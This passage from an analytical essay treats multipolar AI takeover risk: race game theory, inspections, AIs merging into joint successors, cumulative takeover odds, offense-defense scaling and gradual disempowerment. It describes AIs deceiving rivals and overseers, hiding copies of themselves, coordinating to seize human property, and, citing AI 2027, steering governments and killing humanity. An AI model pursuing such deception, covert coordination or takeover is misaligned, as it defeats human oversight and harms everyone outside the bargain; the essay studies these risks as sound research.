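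A state that finished first would then have to control the AI it had built. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. Katzke and Futerman also think that only very rapid progress would leave rivals no time to catch up, and that the risk of losing control should be highest when progress is very rapid. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own government, so a country that raced to protect its democracy might lose that democracy even if it won.

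They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs like these, with A's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's table has the payoffs the other way round in the two cells where only one side races. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back best whatever the other side did, so the version above fits their explanation better. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, about 11%. This is why they say inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

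In another example from the same paper, inspections have to meet a much higher standard. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance of facing one built by China if it doesn't. It treats these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. Inspections would change its decision only if they cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, which means the United States would need to be more than 90% confident that China was holding back. A government that saw less risk of losing control would need even more confidence.

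Whether the race is a trust dilemma depends on what governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about survival. Suppose instead that a government valued ruling the world at 20, mutual restraint at 10 and disaster at 0. If its rival held back, it would race whenever it had a better than even chance of winning and staying in control. If this was true of both governments, and racing was also the better reply to a rival that raced, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

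Writers disagree about which game best describes the race. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from the pessimistic one. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), prefer the stag hunt, and Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The answer depends on how likely each country's leaders think they are to lose control and how much they want to dominate, so no formula can settle it.

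The case for restraint is strongest before anyone has superintelligence. If two projects each had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and an obedient AI, much of the risk that discourages racing would already have passed. Each would then have to decide whether to strike a rival that might strike it.

### Promises and inspections

A promise of restraint is hard to believe if the side making it will soon be too strong to punish. Fearon's leading project attacked its challenger for this reason, although both would have preferred a lasting division. Delaney doubts that anything the United States could say or do before gaining a DSA would bind it afterwards, since international pressure would no longer work.

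Delaney suggests one possible exception. The United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. An AI that reliably refused would limit its owner in a way that no treaty could. But China would have to be sure that the system had the rule and that the United States had no second system without it. Few governments would also want to give up control of their weapon.

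Inspections do not solve this problem directly. As Katzke and Futerman explain, a binding commitment changes what a state gains by cheating, while verification only lets the other side find out. Verification is enough if cheating is worthwhile only when it goes unnoticed. If inspectors had a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would catch 93% of projects that needed a year, but only 36% of those that needed two months. The time they took to discover a project would become the cheater's head start. An agreement therefore has to stop projects far enough from a DSA that the others can catch up or intervene.

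Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control works best for technology whose military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and which is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its size. That argument is less convincing now than it was in 2024, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public and can use the same kinds of chips and data centres for both.

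Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle to agreement between projects that would already gain by striking first, because an inspector who learned where a project kept its computers could tell a rival what to attack.

Governments had made little progress on such agreements by the end of 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor. Perry World House nevertheless sees more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than in many other areas. After a summit in September, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue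 amid AI tensions* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in November that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead. If both countries kept to the rule, an attack started by an AI would be less likely, but either president could still order an attack. The agreement does not limit how capable either country's AI may become.

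*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, describes a much stronger agreement, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox, of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, summarise the plan as a verified ban on runaway improvement of AI by AI, followed by a cautious decade in which people learn to make AI safe, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible.

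The plan relies on each country being able to see the other's AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a response to the scenario, explains that the two countries would regulate advanced AI jointly, so neither would have to fear that the other was cutting corners to get ahead. Openness would also make leads smaller, because the leader in Kokotajlo's 2019 model stayed ahead by hoarding ideas, which it could not do if its rival could read them. A single winner would become less likely, but if the deal collapsed, both countries could start racing from nearly the same position, and several projects might gain a DSA within a short time of each other.

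Kokotajlo told Lawfare that one thing he might regret about the scenario is that almost nothing important happens in it until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States is more likely to get a deal if it regulates its own companies first. He was encouraged that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI down and should coordinate this internationally. He was also encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the petition.

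### Bargains between AI systems

AI systems might find it easier than governments to make lasting promises. In a 2019 LessWrong post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, suggested that AIs could coordinate easily by merging. Two AIs would design a successor that pursued a combination of their goals, check that it did, and hand over their resources to it. Neither would have to trust the other afterwards, because they would have become a single party.

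Fearon's leading project could not trust its challenger to keep sharing. Merging would solve this problem, because a joint successor built to devote 70% of its resources to the leader's goals and 30% to the challenger's would have no reason to change the split.

Choosing the successor's goals takes some care. Dai's example of a combination was a weighted average. Suppose the successor gives a weight of 0.7 to A's goal and 0.3 to B's, and each AI values every unit of resources equally. The successor would get the highest weighted total by giving everything to A, because each unit counts for more there. B would never agree, so the two would need to fix the shares in advance or draw lots. If each AI instead valued every doubling of its resources equally, the same weights would produce a 70–30 split. So the AIs that Bostrom worried about most, those whose desire for resources never diminishes,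 would also need a more carefully written bargain.

Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might also let countries make binding commitments and help them monitor arms agreements. An AI negotiator could perhaps examine a rival's secrets, report only whether the rival was complying, and then be deleted.

All this requires each side to know the goals of the other's AI. Today's systems are neural networks, which contain no readable list of goals. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested. An AI might show its rival one set of files and run another, or keep hidden copies of itself. The handover would also be dangerous, since whichever side gave up its computers first would be defenceless. The AIs could transfer them in small steps, but that would take time, and a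 rival that was losing its chance to act might not wait.

Current models made no concessions in Payne's simulated crises, which suggests that they are not especially good at compromise. But those games were about war between countries, and the models could not inspect one another or build a joint successor.

*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, describes a merger in detail. In the ending where the United States keeps racing, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have different goals, both unintended by their developers. Both AIs would rather compromise than risk a world war, so they steer their governments into a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. New chips can run only Consensus-1, and the two countries gradually retire the old ones. Consensus-1 serves the bargain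 between the two AIs, although people believe it will serve both nations. It later wipes out humanity with biological weapons.

In the other ending, the American AI is loyal to the small group that controls it, and DeepCent-2 still has its own goals. DeepCent-2 is in the weaker position and has little to bargain with except the threat of war. It secretly betrays the Chinese government in return for a minority share of the resources of deep space.

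The story is useful mainly for showing how the parts of such a deal might fit together. The special chips are used to verify compliance, and the joint successor commits both sides to the deal. The story also shows that peace between two powerful AIs can be a disaster for everyone else.

### Trade, law and the people outside the bargain

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, thinks a violent takeover is less likely than *AI 2027* suggests. He expects there to be many AIs with different goals, which would usually get more of what they wanted by working, trading and compromising than by fighting. War is risky and destroys wealth, and laws and markets already offer another way to settle disputes.

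Barnett has also argued for giving AIs legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, partly so that they have something to lose. Under the decision rule for a holder, an AI with more to lose would need a higher chance of success before it attacked. The rights would do little to restrain an AI that was almost certain to win, unless it valued its place in society nearly as much as victory.

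Another argument is that AIs would respect human property because robbing people would weaken the laws that protect the AIs' own property. Hanson has made a version of this argument, and Dai's post was partly a reply to it. Dai argued that if AIs can coordinate easily, they can agree to take what people own and still enforce the law among themselves. Human societies have often acted similarly, enforcing contracts among citizens while taking land from people who did not count as citizens.

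Suppose two AIs and humanity share resources worth 100, of which people hold 30. A war between the AIs would use up 40, so they make peace. Together they could take the human share by using up 5, which would leave them with a gain of 25. Their peace with each other does not prevent this. People would keep their share only if taking it used up more than 30, or if people produced enough that the AIs did better by leaving it with them. AIs that could seize the human share together would have what Carlsmith calls a coordination DSA, even if neither could seize it alone.

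Barnett's view is most plausible while AIs are numerous, have different goals and depend on the human economy. People who want to be included in the bargain would do best to secure their place during that period, and to keep a way to enforce it that the AIs could not agree to disable.

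## What several holders change in a slow takeoff

Several projects could each gain a first-strike advantage during a slow takeoff, and people could lose control of the world even if no project did. These possibilities cast doubt on two premises that people often rely on when they expect a slow takeoff to be safe, namely that gradual progress will leave nobody with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and that nobody can take over without one.

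### From a slow takeoff to no takeover

The claim that a slow takeoff leaves nobody with a DSA assumes that close rivals can offset the leader's lead. They can do that only if they survive the leader's attack. If a surprise attack would disable them, being nearly equal doesn't protect them, and it may mean they could disable the leader in the same way. Close rivals make an unconditional advantage unlikely, but several projects could still hold first-strike advantages at once if the window for a successful strike lasts longer than the lags between projects.

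The claim that there can be no takeover without a DSA also has exceptions. A weak AI might attack despite poor odds and get lucky. A group of AI systems might take over together when none could alone. People might also hand over control gradually, without any attack.

A project with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) may not try to take over, and Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that one that tries may fail through bad luck. Many people who expect a race to superintelligence nevertheless infer a takeover from a DSA. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the common assumption that whoever reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first will either lock in its advantage forever or lose control of an AI that kills everybody.

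A short formula shows what each line of reasoning leaves out. Let *d* be the chance that somebody gains a DSA, *t* the chance that a holder then tries to take over and succeeds, and *l* the chance that people lose control if nobody gains a DSA. The total chance of losing control is

*dt* + (1 − *d*)*l*.

People who trust a slow takeoff assume that *d* and *l* are both zero, and people who think a DSA settles the outcome assume that *t* is 100%. If *d* is 40%, *t* is 30% and *l* is 10%, the total is 18%. Suppose a slower takeoff halved *d* to 20% but gave people more time to become dependent on AI, which raised *l* to 20%. The total would then be 22%, so the slower takeoff would be slightly more dangerous even though it made a DSA half as likely.

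### How the risk accumulates

A holder that does not attack this month can still attack next month. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists this continuous risk of takeover attempts among the dangers of a world with many AGI projects. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of trying to take over in any month, the chance that at least one tries within *m* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nm*). The table shows this chance when *p* is 0.5%.

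| Holders | 2 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 21.4% | 38.2% |

A fast takeoff can be roughly modeled as one holder over two months, and a slow takeoff as four holders over 24 months. If each holder has the same monthly chance of making an attempt, about 0.5%, the chance of at least one attempt is 1% in the fast takeoff and 38% in the slow one. To lower the slow takeoff's chance to 1%, each holder's monthly chance would have to fall to about 0.01%.

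The comparison may overstate the relative danger of the slow takeoff, because a holder with no serious rivals has less to fear from attacking. If the single holder in the fast takeoff had a 21% chance of attacking each month, it would be about as dangerous over two months as the four cautious holders over two years.

The holders' decisions are also unlikely to be independent. AI systems with similar training might refrain for the same reasons and attack in response to the same crisis. If all four always made the same choice, the chance of any attempt over 24 months would be 11% instead of 38%, but in any attempt all four would attack at once.

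Holders are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose one potential holder in twenty has a 10% chance of attacking each month and the other nineteen would never attack. The average chance in the first month is still 0.5%, but the chance that any of four holders attacks within two years is only about 17%, because most groups of four would not include a reckless holder. In that case, finding the reckless project matters much more than reducing the number of projects.

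Adding holders may change how each of them behaves. If fear of retaliation cut each holder's monthly chance of making an attempt to a quarter, four holders would be no more likely to produce an attempt than one holder alone. If fear of being struck first instead doubled each holder's monthly chance from 0.5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the four makes an attempt within 24 months would be 62%. The second case is more relevant to rivals that would each gain an advantage by striking first.

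Finally, the 38% is the chance of an attempt, and an attempt can fail. If half of all attempts succeeded and failed attempts changed nothing, the chance of a takeover would be 21%. But a failed attempt would probably change a great deal. It might start a war between the remaining holders, or frighten governments into shutting them down.

### What people can do with the time

A slow takeoff is safer only if people use the time to make each month less dangerous. If the monthly risk stayed constant, a longer takeoff would only add to the total risk. For example, if four holders each had a 0.5% chance of making an attempt every month, there would be a 91% chance that at least one made an attempt within ten years. If people halved the monthly chance every six months, the chance of at least one attempt would be 20% after two years and would never rise much above 21%, however long the holders remained.

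*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a sympathetic reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy, describes how a slow takeoff could help researchers, governments and the public prepare. Researchers could test safety methods on powerful systems and use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Governments, which usually write rules in response to events, could see what needed regulating. Ordinary people could learn to use AI and protect themselves from it. The essay acknowledges that a slow takeoff also brings in more actors and spreads powerful models more widely. A commenter objected that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology.

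To remove a first-strike advantage, potential targets need assets that would survive the strike. A government could keep copies of its AI models offline, store spare chips at several sites and make sure engineers could run power stations by hand. An attacker would then have to destroy the backups as well as the main systems. Much of this work takes about the same time however fast AI improves, so a slow takeoff leaves more time to finish it.

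The most dangerous time might come just before defenders finished, when a holder could attack because it would soon lose the chance. Defenders could reduce this danger by protecting the most important systems first and keeping the completion date secret.

A slow takeoff also gives people a chance to learn from failed attacks. A failed takeover attempt would show defenders which protections had worked, and might persuade governments to act. But people could draw the wrong lesson from smaller failures. If a company corrected every deception it noticed, its AI might end up deceiving it less often or just more skilfully, and the company couldn't tell which until something serious went wrong.

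### How attack and defence change with investment

Attackers and defenders will both use AI, so progress during a slow takeoff may favor either side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when both sides invest more in the same conflict, the added investment tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border achieves little, because the attacker can go round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as effective. France left such a gap before 1940 when it did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

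Their model of cyberattacks is similar. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, so on average it has *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. The table assumes 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
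| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. As both sides find more, the defender leaves fewer for the attacker to use. But even when the defender has found 99 of 100 flaws, the attacker can still expect to have one it can use, and one might be enough for a takeover. Defenders would therefore have to be very thorough before this pattern protected them from a holder.

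Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, and enough investment must let the defender fully defend every point. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at any point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they could block every path to a target. If the defender fired one interceptor at each missile, and each had an 80% chance of stopping it, then on average 2 of 10 missiles would get through, or 200 of 1,000. More investment on both sides would therefore help the attacker without limit.

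The software model also leaves out new flaws. If AI doubled the amount of software, and with it the number of flaws, each side would have to find twice as many to find the same share, and the attacker would then have twice as many to use. But attackers and defenders with similar AI tools might find the same flaws, which would help the defender. A holder whose best AI was private would lose less from this overlap than one using a model that everybody had.

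*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result helps defenders only if they invest. A water company that never updates its software gains nothing from better tools for finding flaws. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which AI can erode existing defences as well as strengthen attacks. Larger defences give AI more to erode, so a defender's initial advantage can shrink as the defender spends more. The model compares the effect of a little more spending by each side, while Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the results when both sides scale up together, so the two do not contradict each other.

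Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's. *Deception and Detection* (International Security) argues that defenders have more to gain from automation, while CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that newer AI may benefit attackers more. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects attackers to gain in the short term and defenders in the long term, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models. The outlook is worse in biology, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

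If attack gains first and defence later, the middle of a slow takeoff could be its most dangerous part, because several projects could exploit gaps that defenders had not yet closed. The period when defence catches up might be dangerous too. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states fare worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they must spend heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. When attack has a very strong advantage, wars are more likely but tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. This may not hold for a war for control of the world, since even a quick and cheap war could have a permanent outcome.

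Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the benefit of moving first as a separate question, and they draw no conclusion about whether their pattern makes war more likely. Their work bears on how long a window of advantage might last, but it does not show how many projects would have one.

### Points of no return

Kokotajlo wrote in his 2021 review that he had come to focus less on DSAs and more on "points of no return". *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines this point as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. If an AI took over in month 24 of a slow takeoff but people could have prevented it only until month 9, the last fifteen months would not have helped them.

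He gives three examples in which this day comes before any AI rules the world. In the first, a project has built an AGI it cannot make safe and has not released it. Others will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. In the second, weak AIs throughout the economy earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing progress. In the third, AI that is good only at persuasion has made public debate so partisan that governments and AI companies will not take the risk seriously.

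None of these examples requires any project to hold a DSA, and each could happen while several projects were still far from one. This makes the point of no return a better guide to when people need to act, though it is harder to identify. Political opposition can weaken after a disaster, so a point that seemed final might not be. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun, in which case no single day would mark the change.

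The idea of a DSA is still useful for deciding what to prevent, because people can use it to identify particular abilities of concern, such as disabling a rival's data centres. The disaster Kokotajlo considered most plausible in the review involved something close to a DSA. Powerful AI systems would decide together to leave the human order and form their own coalition, much as people might launch a coup or a revolution. The coalition would have what Carlsmith calls a coordination DSA.

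### Losing control with no holder

People could also lose control without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

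If AI replaced most of those people, companies and governments would have less reason to give them what they wanted. A government funded by taxes on AI profits could ignore its citizens more safely than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to companies that did not. The winners could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change.

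In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, while AI systems make most of the decisions. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Neither outcome requires any AI to seek power or coordinate with others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a similar process in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which people give up control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

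Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as resistance from people who are losing power. He expects strong movements for and against AI, and argues that the largest disruption might come from people's expectations, before the technology arrives. Even false beliefs can be disruptive. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and a government that wrongly thought a rival was about to gain a DSA might start a war.

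Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to stay passive, but resistance may come too late. Strikes are much less powerful once AI can quickly replace the workers. A country that restricted AI by itself might also fall behind one that did not. Resistance therefore has the best chance while people still do most of the work, and several countries would probably have to restrict AI together.

Gradual loss of control might also give more AIs a decisive strategic advantage, even if AI stopped improving. If companies had already put AI in charge of their factories and power stations, an AI would not have to build its own before a takeover, so a less capable system could succeed.

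### One project or several

If more holders mean more chances of an attack, merging AI projects could reduce that risk. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the overall effect of merging Western projects very unclear. Its best guess, given with great uncertainty, is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation could also reduce some of it. Competition also sometimes encourages companies to make safer products and expose each other's failures. The effect on China is harder to predict. A single project with all the West's chips might build a longer lead, which would give it time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by trying harder to steal Western models. A merged project would have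 fewer separate systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more valuable target.

Forethought is more confident about power. A merged project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, so someone could more easily build an AI secretly loyal to a few people. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI to the public, and would probably work more closely with the American government. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise suggests that having several projects could ease much of the worry about one dominant project.

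Calculating the accumulated risk helps to compare these dangers. If four holders each have a 0.5% chance per month of attempting a takeover, and half of attempts succeed, the chance of a takeover within two years is 21%. If a merged project with no rivals had the same monthly chance of trying but would succeed 95% of the time, the two-year risk would be 11%, so the merger would roughly halve it. But if the lack of rivals more than doubled the monthly chance of an attempt, the merger would make a takeover more likely. People who distrust a single project think such an increase is quite possible, since nobody would be left to stop the project.

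The comparison also makes the merger look better than it is because a merger of Western projects would leave out China's. If the merged project and a Chinese one both then gained first-strike advantages, the world would have two holders, each backed by a whole state.

Another argument for concentrating power concerns weapons. If AI made it cheap to design something that could kill billions of people and that nobody could defend against, safety would depend on how few people had access to it. If there were 1,000 owners, each with a 0.01% chance of using the weapon in a given year, the chance that somebody would use it that year would be about 10%. With ten owners, it would be about 0.1%. Better defences might not help enough, because an attacker could release two diseases at once against a country prepared for one. On this view, the United States and China should keep the most dangerous AI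 to themselves and prevent anyone else from building it, much as they have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

People who make this argument accept that everyone else would depend on a few rulers, but think the public could still live well. AI would make goods so cheap that a ruler who cared only slightly about other people could support all of them with a tiny share of the world's output. Rulers who cared could also threaten to retaliate against any other ruler who tried to harm the public.

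The obvious objection is that this monopoly makes billions of people depend on the goodwill of a handful, with no way to remove them. A ruler might value obedience more than other people's comfort, and the few who cared might lose their power to retaliate. To establish the monopoly, the first holders would also have to stop everyone else, by force if necessary, which could cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

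The argument about weapons also conflates the number of AI projects with the number of people who can use AI to make weapons. Four projects could sell medical and business tools to everyone while refusing to help anyone design a pathogen, and governments could separately control the laboratories and materials needed to make one. Alternatively, a single project could train the most powerful models while many companies adapt and sell them. Forethought mentions such arrangements but warns that the project could abandon them once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with real competitors has to keep selling to survive.
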